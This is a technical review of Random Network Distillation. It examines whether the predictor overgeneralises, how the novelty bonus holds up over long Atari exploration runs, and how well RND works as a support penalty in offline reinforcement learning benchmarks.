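The two scores would still differ somewhat even if the theory were exactly right, because both are estimates from a finite sample. With 512 networks, the estimated variance at a point has a standard deviation of about 6% of its true value, as does an RND error averaged over 512 outputs. The two scores would therefore typically differ by about 9% at a given point.

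In the infinite-width limit, the labels cancel out exactly. RND never uses the labels used to train the ensemble, so its agreement with the ensemble is evidence that they also cancel out approximately at finite width.

The experiment is a good check on the theory, but it has little bearing on the worry that the predictor could copy the target. Ten points cover three-dimensional space thinly, and a typical test point is roughly one standard deviation from the nearest one. Ten points are far too few to determine the target, whereas the observations from a standard RND run might come close. The experiment also does not test whether both scores are low at some unfamiliar points.

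### The middle of a circle

Jeong and colleagues looked for such points directly. They trained a standard RND predictor on points around a circle in the plane and mapped its error over the surrounding area. They also calculated each location's distance to the nearest training point. These distances distinguished a well-covered band around the circle from a hole in the middle that was far from all the data.

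The error was low in the hole as well as in the band, and the ranges of errors in the two regions overlapped, so no threshold could separate them cleanly. Some areas outside the circle had a high error, so the predictor had not copied the target everywhere. But a program that used the error to judge familiarity would treat the hole as part of the data.

To make the failure precise, Jeong and colleagues define a standard that a good novelty score should meet. There must be two distances, r_in < r_out, and two error levels, ε < γ, such that

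- every location within r_in of a training point has an error of at most ε;
- every location at least r_out from all training points has an error of at least γ.

For example, a score would pass if every location within 0.1 of the data had an error below 0.001 and every location more than 0.5 away had an error above 0.002. The criterion is strict, since a single distant location with a low error is enough to fail it, but on the circle standard RND fails over a whole region. The result also depends on how distance is measured. Distance in the plane is easy to interpret, but two game screens can differ in many pixels and still show almost the same situation. Jeong and colleagues offer the criterion as a diagnostic rather than a universal requirement.

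The formula for very wide networks explains why the middle is vulnerable. Suppose that training points cover a circle of radius 1 densely, that the target and predictor share the kernel exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ sets its width, and that the predictor starts at zero. The centre and a point at distance 2 from the centre are then both at distance 1 from the nearest data, but after complete training their expected errors differ:

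| Kernel width ℓ | Error at the centre | Error at distance 2 from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.09 |

With a narrow kernel, the centre and the point outside are both clearly unfamiliar. With the widest kernel, the error is low at both points, and the error at the centre is only about a sixth of the error outside. The centre is a gap in the data, like the gap between two training inputs on a line.

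In this calculation, the error on the circle goes to zero, so even an error of 0.015 at the centre would eventually be detectable. In the experiment, the errors in the two regions overlapped because the trained predictor still had some error in the band and no more in the hole. Better optimisation might make the hole easier to detect, just as longer training improved the contrast in the example with one training input. The circle test is strong evidence that the predictor overgeneralises, but not that a more powerful optimiser causes this.

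The errors in the experiment were also small in absolute terms, and Jeong and colleagues multiplied them by 10,000 to plot them. Errors this small can still work as an exploration bonus because the program rescales the bonus. But they might have no effect when used with a fixed threshold or penalty weight chosen on another dataset.

### Spirals, crescents and rings

Jeong and colleagues found similar failures on other two-dimensional datasets, where standard RND often gave low errors away from the data. An appendix covers four shapes: separate clusters, a ring with a gap, a spiral and two interlocking crescents.

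Jeong and colleagues tested a variant of RND that trains one predictor on ten random targets. Its score has two terms, and the main one is the squared difference between the predictor's output and the average of the ten targets. They report that this term behaves much like ordinary RND. It separated the general area of the data from places far away but missed finer structure, such as the space between neighbouring turns of the spiral.

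The networks in this test had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 32 outputs, and the predictor trained for 5,000 passes through the data, which gave it ample opportunity to learn the targets on the training points. But the average of ten targets could be smoother than a single target, so the result applies to standard RND only by analogy.

Jeong and colleagues judge these maps mostly by eye, and for this variant they use a linear colour scale, on which two low errors can look the same even if one is several times the other. An agent choosing between two nearby places could still use that difference. Jeong and colleagues also had a reason to choose shapes on which the standard method does badly, because they propose a replacement for its random target network. Still, the failures occur where the theory predicts them, in narrow spaces with data on several sides.

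### Larger and deeper predictors

"Sufficiently powerful" could mean that the predictor is larger. In another test, Jeong and colleagues varied the width of the predictor's hidden layers from 32 to 256 neurons. They used the two crescents as data and random cosine waves, rather than a random network, as the target. At every width, the error stayed low near the data and higher elsewhere. Width mainly changed how smooth the boundary was.

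Making the predictor eight times wider therefore did not erase the signal. This is limited evidence about standard RND, because Jeong and colleagues designed the cosine waves to be hard to extrapolate. A wider predictor may have more success with a target that is already smooth.

Using the same cosine target, they also compared the RND error with their theoretical formula at 484 grid locations, for hidden layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. The correlation between the error and the formula rose from about 0.65 with 4 outputs to about 0.97 with 64 outputs, while the three widths gave almost identical results. But the paper defines the error in this comparison using the kernel approximation of the predictor, so the agreement mainly shows that averaging over more outputs reduces noise. It is weaker evidence about what a fully trained network would do.

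Some designers deliberately make the predictor larger than the target. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes an RND detector for situations unlike those in a robot's training data. Its inputs are embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise the robot's observations. The predictor copies the layout of the target's first three layers and adds two more. Its hidden layers have 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024 neurons, so the connections between them alone contain about 21 million weights.

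Extra layers make it easier for the predictor to match the target on familiar observations, which is necessary to avoid false alarms. They also make the predictor's structure different from the target's, so the two networks may generalise differently. Whether this raises or lowers the error on unfamiliar observations depends on both networks' kernels, not just the number of weights.

### Why the digits and the circle give different results

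The digit test and the circle test are compatible because their unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in different ways. In the plane, any three points that don't lie on one line determine a linear function everywhere. A circle of data therefore fixes the linear part of the target completely, and only the target's curvature can cause errors. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but images of zeros vary in far fewer than 784 directions, so they leave much of even the linear part undetermined. A seven differs from the zeros in some of the remaining directions, where the error can stay high however well the predictor fits the zeros.

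A new situation in a game can contain something unfamiliar, such as a room whose walls change the screen in ways the predictor was not trained on, or it can combine familiar parts. Suppose an agent has seen room A with and without a key in its inventory, but room B only without the key. If the target's output were the sum of one number for the room and another for the inventory, it might be 0.5 for room A without the key, 0.8 for room A with it and 0.1 for room B without it. The key adds 0.3, so the output for room B with the key would have to be 0.4. A predictor that had learned the two separate effects would predict this exactly, and the new combination would earn no bonus.

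Real target networks are not exactly additive, so some error would normally remain. The smaller this error is, the more easily leftover errors on familiar screens can hide it. In Montezuma's Revenge, carrying a key into a room with a locked door is an important new situation, even though the agent may have seen the key and the room separately many times. Gradient descent could erase the bonus in such a case if the predictor learned to combine the parts as the target does, even without copying the target everywhere.

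## Does the bonus last through long training runs?

In a test on fixed data, the experimenter knows which inputs the predictor has never seen. In a reinforcement-learning run, the agent gathers its own data, often for billions of frames, and researchers usually record the bonus as an average over the states the agent visits. That average can fall because the agent has seen everything it can reach, which means the bonus has worked as intended. It can also fall because the predictor has generalised to states the agent has not reached, and exploration can then stop too early.

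### Telling the causes apart

The bonus that an agent collects comes only from states it visits, so it can't distinguish these cases. The following numbers are invented to show why:

| | Error on visited screens | Error on screens from unreached rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later, if the agent has seen what it can reach | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Later, if the predictor has overgeneralised | 0.01 | 0.01 |

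To tell them apart, an experimenter could collect screens from rooms the agent has never entered, for example by recording a human player. The experimenter would measure the predictor's error on these screens at regular intervals, without ever training it on them. They would also need to measure the error on new screens from familiar rooms, because the bonus works only if unreached rooms score higher. Both measurements should use the raw error, because the rescaled bonus can stay steady while the raw error falls a thousandfold.

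An agent may also collect little bonus because its policy no longer visits places where the bonus is still high. The prediction error on unreached rooms would then be high too, so the experimenter would also have to check whether a better policy could reach them.

Burda and colleagues did not publish a measurement of this kind for their Atari agents, so their long runs provide only indirect evidence.

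### The 2018 Atari runs

A default run lasted 1.97 billion frames, a little over a year of play at the game's normal speed. In one experiment, Burda and colleagues trained agents with the bonus as their only reward. These agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. Their game scores also rose for a while, because an agent needs keys to get into new rooms, but the scores did not stay high. Once picking up an object had become repetitive, the bonus for it faded, as intended, and the agent had no reason to keep doing it.

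Other agents trained on the task reward as well. Their mean scores at the end of training were:

| Game | RND | No bonus | Bonus for predicting the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The average human score on Montezuma's Revenge is 4,753. RND greatly improved results on that game and on Private Eye, but made little or no difference on Pitfall!, Gravitar and Solaris.

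The paper also plots the bonus over the first episode in which an agent picked up a torch, after passing through 17 rooms. The bonus spiked most at the torch and less at rare events the agent had already experienced several times, so a new event still stood out after a lot of exploration. But this is a single episode, and the agent did reach the torch. The agent would have had less reason to approach an object with a falsely low error, so such an object would probably not appear in this kind of plot.

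The agents had more trouble with the last room of the level, which is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. An agent therefore has to save two keys for the last doors and give up the immediate reward for opening two easier ones. The agents rarely did this. Burda and colleagues say the bonus for saving keys was too small, and conclude that RND can't handle exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time. Discounting is probably part of the reason, since at a discount factor of 0.99 a bonus 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its value. Overgeneralisation could also contribute, because arriving at the last doors with two keys combines things the agent has already seen separately. The published results don't show which matters more.

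### Holding the predictor back

Burda and colleagues kept the predictor's batch the size it had been in their first experiments, with 32 parallel games, so that adding games would not make the bonus fade sooner. The share of the data that the predictor trained on therefore fell as the number of games rose:

| Parallel games | Observations per loop | Share used for the predictor | Predictor's batch |
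|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,096 | 100% | 4,096 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 25% | 4,096 |
| 256 | 32,768 | 12.5% | 4,096 |
| 1,024 | 131,072 | 3.125% | 4,096 |

For example, suppose the bonus in a new room halves every 10 loops, and the policy needs 30 loops to learn to reach the room reliably. By then, an eighth of the bonus is left. If the predictor learned four times as fast, the bonus would halve 12 times in those 30 loops, and only about 0.02% would be left. The agent might never learn the route, even if the error in rooms beyond it were still high. A stronger optimiser can therefore hurt exploration even when the predictor doesn't overgeneralise.

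Agents trained on more parallel games scored higher. With a recurrent policy, which carries a memory from one step to the next, the mean score was 10,070 after about 16 billion frames with 1,024 games, and 7,570 after 1.6 billion frames with 32 games and extra training time. One of the 32-game runs visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once. The comparison fits the idea that the policy has to adapt quickly enough as the bonus changes, but larger batches can also help a policy in other ways. The paper reports no large run in which the predictor trained on all the data, so it does not show how much restricting the predictor's data helped.

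Later work has also restricted or tuned the predictor's training. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), a study of continuous control, uses a mask to select which of the 256 samples in each batch count toward the predictor's loss. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tried six learning rates for the predictor, from 0.00005 to 0.005. They chose 0.0001 because, with a suitable weight on the bonus, it gave the best final score on Montezuma's Revenge.

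This means researchers adjusted the optimiser's strength to make exploration work. Their results show that the bonus stays useful for long enough with some ordinary optimisers, but don't show that it would with a stronger one.

### Lingering near danger

Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones.

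If they are right, the predictor had not generalised fully from safe screens to dangerous ones, even though a screen with the agent above a skull differs by only a few pixels from one with the agent beside it. This is some evidence against the objection, since a perfect copy of the target would have no error on either kind of screen.

However, the bonus near the skull should also fade as the agent keeps jumping. The bonus may last because the agent and the skull can be in many different positions, or because the predictor trains on only part of the data. It may also have become very small. Rescaling magnifies whatever differences remain, so an agent with no other reward can follow a tiny difference in prediction error. We can tell from its behaviour that dangerous states earned a larger bonus than safe ones, but not how much larger.

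### A common test for several bonuses

In the 2018 comparison, Ali Taïga and colleagues tested several bonuses with the same agent, Rainbow, which learns from a store of past experience. They trained it with sticky actions for 200 million frames per game, far more data than most earlier work used. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes a random one.

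RND averaged close to 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far more than the baseline, but two older pseudo-count methods did equally well. The bonuses gave no visible advantage on the six other games with sparse rewards and difficult exploration, and the baseline was clearly better on Gravitar. Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress on Montezuma's Revenge may have come from other changes to the agents.

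They then extended training to 1 billion frames. Scores on most of the hard games levelled off, and some fell. On Montezuma's Revenge, only RND benefited from the extra training. The researchers suggest that agents eventually stop making progress and that their bonus "may collapse", leaving little to drive exploration. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) later introduced a method that was also motivated by RND's shortcomings.

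The evidence that the bonus collapsed in these Atari runs is weak, because Ali Taïga and colleagues plotted scores rather than bonuses. Even if it did collapse, their experiment can't show whether the agents had run out of new things they could reach or the predictor had overgeneralised. They had also tuned the settings for runs of 200 million frames, and they say that tuning for the longer runs would probably have improved the results.

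### When the policy misses the bonus

Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal, in *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, tested whether agents actually collect the bonus that is available. They trained an agent on the RND error alone in a square grid with about 2,500 positions. At several points in training, they compared the total RND error that the agent collected in an episode with the total for a policy that moved at random:

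| Episode | Trained agent | Random policy | Random policy's total as a multiple of the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 218.77 | 41.01 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 14.71 | 27.34 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 21.50 | 35 |
| 25 | 1.36 | 12.03 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 10.64 | 56 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 5.95 | 24 |

By episode 20, a random policy earned about 35 times as much bonus as the trained agent. Novelty remained, but the agent was failing to collect it, so its own bonus would have wrongly suggested that almost none was left. The result did not depend on one setting. Mahankali and colleagues repeated the comparison with four strengths of the term that encourages random actions, and the random policy earned more in 19 of 24 cases.

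The agent probably falls behind because the places with a high bonus keep changing. The policy learns to visit a place that recently had a high error, but the predictor trains on the same visits, so the bonus there may be gone by the time the agent reaches it. For the same reason, Mhammedi and Cohan don't train a policy on the bonus.

Mahankali and colleagues also mapped the error over the whole grid. In one corner it was about zero at episode 10 but close to 0.2 at episode 20, the highest value anywhere. Either the agent had already been there and the predictor had become worse at a familiar place, or it hadn't and the early zero was overgeneralisation that later training reversed. Errors also rose in some places with a much larger predictor, so a lack of capacity does not seem to explain the increase.

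They looked for the same effect in 13 Atari games by repeatedly measuring how much RND error a fixed random policy would collect. That policy always visits the same range of states, so its total should fall steadily as the predictor trains, but in most of the games it didn't. One possible reason is that inputs are whitened using each pixel's running mean and standard deviation. These change as the agent sees new screens, so both networks receive a different input for the same screen. The test shows that the bonus can return in old places, which makes new places harder to distinguish. It can't show whether the error vanishes in rooms the agent hasn't reached, because a random policy mostly visits familiar states.

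Another experiment by Mahankali and colleagues raises doubts about using game scores to judge whether the novelty signal lasts. They replaced the RND error with rewards from a random network whose last-layer weights they regularly redrew. These rewards do not measure novelty, yet on 13 games where RND had done much better than no bonus, they gave about 73% of RND's improvement. The comparison may slightly favour the random rewards, because the experimenters tuned them on one of the 13 games and took RND's settings from earlier work.

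Montezuma's Revenge was an exception. Agents trained on random rewards scored 546 there, compared with 2,496 for RND and almost zero without a bonus. A good score on most Atari games is therefore weak evidence that RND's error still tracks novelty, compared with a good score on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Detachment

An agent can also stop returning to a place where the bonus is still high. Researchers at Uber called this detachment, and VentureBeat's *Uber AI ‘reliably’ completes all stages in Montezuma’s Revenge* (2018) quotes their example. An agent between two mazes explores half of the west maze, then happens to enter the east maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze may still have a high bonus, but the path to it is familiar and earns little, so the agent no longer has a reason to go back.

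Even a perfect novelty score would have this problem, because visit counts would also give a low bonus along the familiar path. The Uber researchers' solution, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of game states it has found, returns to one of them, and explores from there.

Mhammedi and Cohan's method also returns to earlier states, but it uses the RND error to help choose which ones. They report that their search needs about a tenth as many environment steps as standard methods that train a policy on a bonus. This is some of the best evidence that the predictor is not the main obstacle in these games, because if its error had collapsed in most new places, it would have worked poorly for the search too.

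However, this evidence is indirect. The search uses the RND error only to break ties in task reward, and in some experiments it compares just 32 states at a time. It can therefore work if the error ranks a few candidates correctly, even if the error isn't high in every unreached room. The search also requires a simulator that can restore a saved state, whereas an ordinary agent has to walk back through the familiar rooms.

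### Language models and robots

In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied RND to language models learning to solve mathematical problems. The usual reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, so on a hard problem nearly every attempt gets no reward. Their method passes each complete response through a small target network and a predictor, and gives a bonus to incorrect responses with a high RND error. On a task of combining four numbers to reach a given total, average accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.4%.

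They also recorded the predictor's loss during training. It fell faster under ordinary training than when the model received the bonus, which they interpret as a sign that the bonus made responses more varied. That is plausible, because a predictor learns repetitive data more easily. But the loss covers only responses the model produced, so we can't tell from it whether the error would still be high on a line of reasoning the model had never tried.

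In this method, the predictor does not control how quickly the bonus fades. According to an appendix, the program rescales the errors within each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 0.5. Errors of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 therefore give the same bonuses as errors of 2, 3 and 4. The program then multiplies the rescaled errors by 40/(40 + n), where n appears to be the number of training steps so far. This factor is 0.5 at step 40 and 0.14 at step 250, when training on this task ends. Gao and colleagues found that accuracy was lower if the bonus faded much faster or much more slowly.

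Rescaling keeps the bonus from shrinking when the error falls overall, but it can also hide a collapse. If the predictor had learned to match the target on all responses, the program would still scale up the tiny remaining differences into full-sized bonuses. The networks also have only one output, so a new response can get a low error by luck.

*Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) uses RND to encourage a simulated humanoid to try different foot positions on different terrain. Without the bonus, the robot barely lifted its feet, apparently to avoid falling. The bonus had a fixed weight, and the predictor's middle layer had 32 neurons, compared with 64 in the target's. A narrower predictor may be unable to copy the target exactly, which would leave some error however long it trained. But that error could also remain on familiar foot positions,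 where it would not indicate novelty.

### Montezuma's Revenge today

Within weeks of the RND paper, VentureBeat reported that Go-Explore averaged over 400,000, compared with the previous record, RND's best mean score of 10,070. Mhammedi and Cohan report the best results by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture among methods that use no game-specific knowledge. Once their search has found successful routes, they train a policy to reproduce them.

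*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that set a new record on ten difficult Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of play. Its largest gains were on games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Wayfarer identifies features of its experience that change slowly, such as which part of the level it is in, and learns skills that increase or decrease each one. It rewards each skill for the change in its feature instead of using a novelty bonus, so this reward does not depend on a prediction error that fades as places become familiar.

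## Does the score work as a measure of support in offline learning?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of past behaviour, without letting the agent act. It suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error could be dangerous. The learner tries to improve on the recorded behaviour, but it can't check whether a new action works. It therefore needs a support score, which measures how well the dataset covers an action, and the RND error is one candidate.

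### Why unseen actions look good

Many algorithms learn a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards that follows from taking action a in state s. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, the critic learns to output

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum covers every action a′ possible in s′. The dataset may contain nothing about most of these actions, and for them the critic's output is a guess.

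Taking the maximum turns random errors into overestimates. Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten estimates is too high by 1.54 on average, and with 100 actions this rises to 2.51. These errors accumulate because the target for each step uses the estimates for the next. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 1.54 at every later step adds up to about 152.

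When an online agent overvalues an action, it corrects the mistake by trying the action and seeing the real reward. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* that an offline learner cannot do this.

The damage can be severe. D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, scales scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. According to results collected in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used online algorithm, scores 0.7 on a dataset that consists entirely of an expert controlling a one-legged robot. It scores 86.8 on a dataset for a running robot, which covers many more actions because it includes everything another agent tried while learning.

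### Subtracting the score

Rezaeifar and colleagues proposed using an exploration bonus in reverse, which they call anti-exploration. The obvious way is to subtract the score b(s, a) from the reward, but this does almost nothing. The pair (s, a) comes from the dataset, so its score is already close to zero. The overestimate enters through the next action a′, so they subtract the score there:

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)].

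If a program could compute exact values for all states and actions, the two versions would produce the same policies. They differ in practice because an offline learner trains only on recorded state-action pairs.

For example, suppose r = 1 and γ = 0.99, and the next state has two actions. The critic correctly values the recorded one at 5 but values the unseen one at 9, although its true value is 3. Without a penalty, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91, when it should be 5.95. With a penalty of 0.1 on the recorded action and 6 on the unseen one, the adjusted values are 4.9 and 3, and the target is 5.85. But if the predictor overgeneralises and the unseen action's penalty is only 0.2, its adjusted value is 8.8 and the target rises to 9.71. A penalty can also be too high. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, warns that overly cautious uncertainty estimates impede learning, while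 loose ones let a policy exploit unseen actions.

Rezaeifar and colleagues also connect the penalty to a more common approach, which keeps the policy close to an estimate of the policy that produced the data. In their derivation, this estimate gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−cb), where b is the action's score and c is a constant. With c = 1, if an action that occurs in the data scores 0 and one that never occurs scores 3, their probabilities are 95% and 5%. If overgeneralisation lowers the second score to 0.1, the probabilities become 52% and 48%, and the algorithm treats the two actions as almost equally typical of the data.

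### The policy as a second optimiser

Robots have continuous actions, such as the torque at each joint, so a program can't compute Q(s, a) − b(s, a) for every action and pick the maximum. Instead, a policy network proposes an action, and gradient ascent adjusts the network to increase that value. This training pushes the policy toward actions with a low RND error. It acts as a second optimiser, which searches for inputs on which the existing predictor happens to be accurate, whereas the optimiser in Burda and colleagues' objection adjusts the predictor's weights.

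The lower bound from *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* does not rule this out, because it applies to an input chosen without looking at the error, whereas a policy chooses its action because the error is low. With one output, the policy could pick one of the few unseen actions on which the predictor is right by chance. With 128 independent outputs, even the lowest error among 1,000 unseen actions would typically be about 65% of the posterior variance. Using many outputs therefore protects against a policy that exploits chance matches, but not against unseen actions whose posterior variance is itself low.

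Researchers had already trained policies to reduce the RND error in imitation learning. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) fits a predictor to an expert's states and actions, then rewards an agent by exp(−σ × error), where σ is a constant, so the reward is highest when the agent acts as the expert did. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that this method works well with enough expert data but suffers when the data are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) says the method may struggle when the agent's initial behaviour is far from the expert's. The exponential may be part of the reason, because it gives such an agent almost no indication that it is getting closer. If σ × error falls from 10 to 8, the reward rises only from 0.00005 to 0.0003.

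A support score can therefore fail even if it is high on every unseen action, because training the policy may not lower it. Overgeneralisation is a separate problem, in which the score does not penalise unseen actions.

### Can RND tell dataset actions from others?

Rezaeifar and colleagues tested for overgeneralisation on walker2d-medium, a D4RL dataset in which a moderately good policy controls a simulated two-legged walker. They kept the recorded states but replaced the actions in three ways:

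- drawing actions uniformly at random;
- adding Gaussian noise to the recorded actions;
- shuffling the recorded actions among the states.

RND errors differed little between recorded and replaced actions, and results on other datasets were similar. An autoencoder that reconstructs the action using the state distinguished the two much better. Its error was mostly higher for replaced actions and rose with the amount of noise.

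They therefore used the autoencoder's error as the penalty. The resulting algorithm averaged 50.3 on locomotion tasks and 42.6 on tasks with a robot hand, compared with 52.3 and 40.3 for CQL, a leading method at the time. The policy's average penalty also fell smoothly during training. Anti-exploration worked with this penalty, so the doubt was specific to RND. Rezaeifar and colleagues suggest that RND does well in games because random convolutional networks are known to capture meaningful features of images. There is no similar reason to expect random networks to capture meaningful features of a list of joint angles and torques.

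Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on walker2d-medium with random and noisy actions and got a different result. RND separated these actions from the recorded ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 critics. They tentatively attribute the earlier result to a predictor with two layers fewer than its target. This is plausible because a predictor that is too small can't fit the target even on recorded actions, and the remaining error hides the difference between those actions and others. It is hard to check, though, because the 2021 paper gives the layer sizes of the autoencoder but not of the RND networks.

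Making the predictor larger than the target also caused problems. Earlier researchers had advised giving the predictor extra layers so that it could fit the target easily. Nikulin and colleagues found that such a predictor sometimes overgeneralised to unseen actions on tasks with low-dimensional states, and they dropped the extra layers. This is some of the most direct evidence for the original concern, since a more capable predictor gave a weaker signal. But extra layers also change how a predictor generalises, so the result does not show that a stronger optimiser would have the same effect. Making the predictor wider had little effect in Jeong and colleagues' test with two-dimensional data and a cosine target.

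The repeated test also leaves out shuffled actions, which can be harder to detect than random ones. Each action for the walker is a list of six numbers between −1 and 1. A uniformly random action is typically about 1.4 away from the centre of that range, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an action by only about 0.24, so random actions are easy to detect. With shuffled actions, only the combination of state and action is new, as when a game agent carries a familiar key into a familiar room.

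*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* describes a different problem, that after long training RND scores hardly distinguish common inputs from rare ones. Its test uses 100 types of input that appear in the data with different frequencies. The problem matters for an exploration bonus but less for a support score, because all 100 types are in the data and should get a low penalty.

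### A score that the policy could not lower

Nikulin and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was that the policy could not effectively lower the RND error. In the simplest design, the target network receives the state and action concatenated into one list. With this target, the error separated recorded actions from others, but the policy could not reduce it effectively.

In normal training, a policy might keep choosing actions with a high error because the critic assigns them high values. To rule this out, Nikulin and colleagues removed the critic and trained the policy only to lower the RND error in recorded states. The recorded actions have low errors, so a good solution exists, but the policy did not find it when the target used concatenation.

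They fixed this with feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which lets one input change how the network processes the other. If h is a hidden neuron's output computed from the action, for example, FiLM replaces it with

γ(s)h + β(s),

where a small network computes the multiplier γ(s) and the offset β(s) from the state. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.) If h = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a multiplier of 2 gives 1.1 and a multiplier of −1 gives −0.4. The state can thus reverse the effect of an action. With concatenation, the state and the action simply add up in the first layer, and they interact only through the activation functions.

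With FiLM in the target, the policy could lower the error. Nikulin and colleagues also plotted the score's gradient over the actions in a toy problem, and the gradients with FiLM led more reliably to the data. The FiLM layer that made the difference is in the target, although Jeong and colleagues describe the method as a change to the predictor.

The predictor's design mattered too. Nikulin and colleagues kept FiLM in the target and compared four ways for the predictor to combine state and action. Average benchmark scores were 89.6 for concatenation, 67.3 for gating (one input scales the other's features), 99.9 for a bilinear layer (which multiplies entries of the state by entries of the action) and 95.0 for FiLM. Even with a suitable target, a poor choice of predictor could lower the score by about a third.

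The earlier example of a very wide network with one training input suggests why a score can be high in the right places and still be hard to lower. After complete training, the expected error at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²) with narrow kernels and 1 − exp(−d²/100) with kernels ten times wider. The slope of this error tells the policy which way to move:

| Kernels | Error at distance 1 | Slope at distance 1 | Error at distance 3 | Slope at distance 3 |
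|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.0007 |
| Wide | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.055 |

With narrow kernels, an action at distance 3 clearly looks unfamiliar, but the expected error is almost flat there. A single random target also adds fluctuations to the error. With 128 outputs, these produce random slopes of about 0.18, hundreds of times the expected error's slope toward the data. A policy that follows the gradient would mostly follow noise, and could get stuck wherever the error dips slightly.

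With wide kernels, the slope at distance 3 is about 75 times as large, but the error near the data is tiny. Smoothness therefore helps the policy return to the data but makes overgeneralisation more likely. A good support score has to be smooth enough for the policy to follow, yet rise quickly as actions move away from the data. FiLM may improve this balance by changing how the target varies with the action, but the experiments do not test that explanation directly.

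### Benchmark results

Nikulin and colleagues combined the RND penalty with SAC. They report results comparable to ensemble-based methods and far better than other methods without an ensemble. The table compares their averages over four runs with later averages over ten runs from a second paper by the same four researchers. The later averages and the other rows are taken from the results collected in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal in a maze.

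| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without a penalty | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| IQL | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 76.8 |
| SAC with the RND penalty, four runs | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| SAC with the RND penalty, ten runs | 82.6 | 60.9 |

The penalty clearly works on the locomotion tasks. If the policy had often found overvalued actions with a falsely low error, its results would have been closer to those of SAC alone. The AntMaze results are less reliable. In the ten-run set, the average on the simplest maze was 97.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, but on one medium-sized maze it was 38.5 with a standard deviation of 29.4. The scores don't show whether overgeneralisation, a penalty that the policy could not lower, or something else in training caused the weak runs.

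A method can also get such results without a novelty score. ReBRAC penalises the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, without estimating support. Compared with the ten-run RND results, it did about as well on locomotion and better on AntMaze.

Tuning is another reason for caution, because choosing the best penalty weight usually means trying the trained policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Rezaeifar and colleagues used one pair of penalty weights for all locomotion tasks and another for all robot-hand tasks. Nikulin and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each dataset.

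Jeong and colleagues argue that standard RND does not penalise unsupported actions enough, and several later variants do better on average. But their offline experiments compare task scores, which depend on both how large the penalty is and how easily the policy can lower it.

### Searching for actions with a falsely low error

Random or noisy actions are a weak test for a score that a policy will optimise. If only one unseen action in 10,000 has a falsely low error, a histogram will hardly show it, but gradient descent may lead the policy straight to it. A better test would let an optimiser choose the actions, then measure both their RND error and their distance from actions recorded in similar states:

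| RND error of the chosen action | Distance from recorded actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The policy can't lower the score |
| Low | Large | The predictor has overgeneralised |
| Low | Small | The score leads the policy to the data |

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ran a related test on ensembles that predict the next state. It checked how well their uncertainty tracked the true prediction error, first on data from policies other than those that produced the training data, and then on data that arise when a policy exploits the model's mistakes. The second check is the relevant one here because the policy's optimisation selects the inputs.

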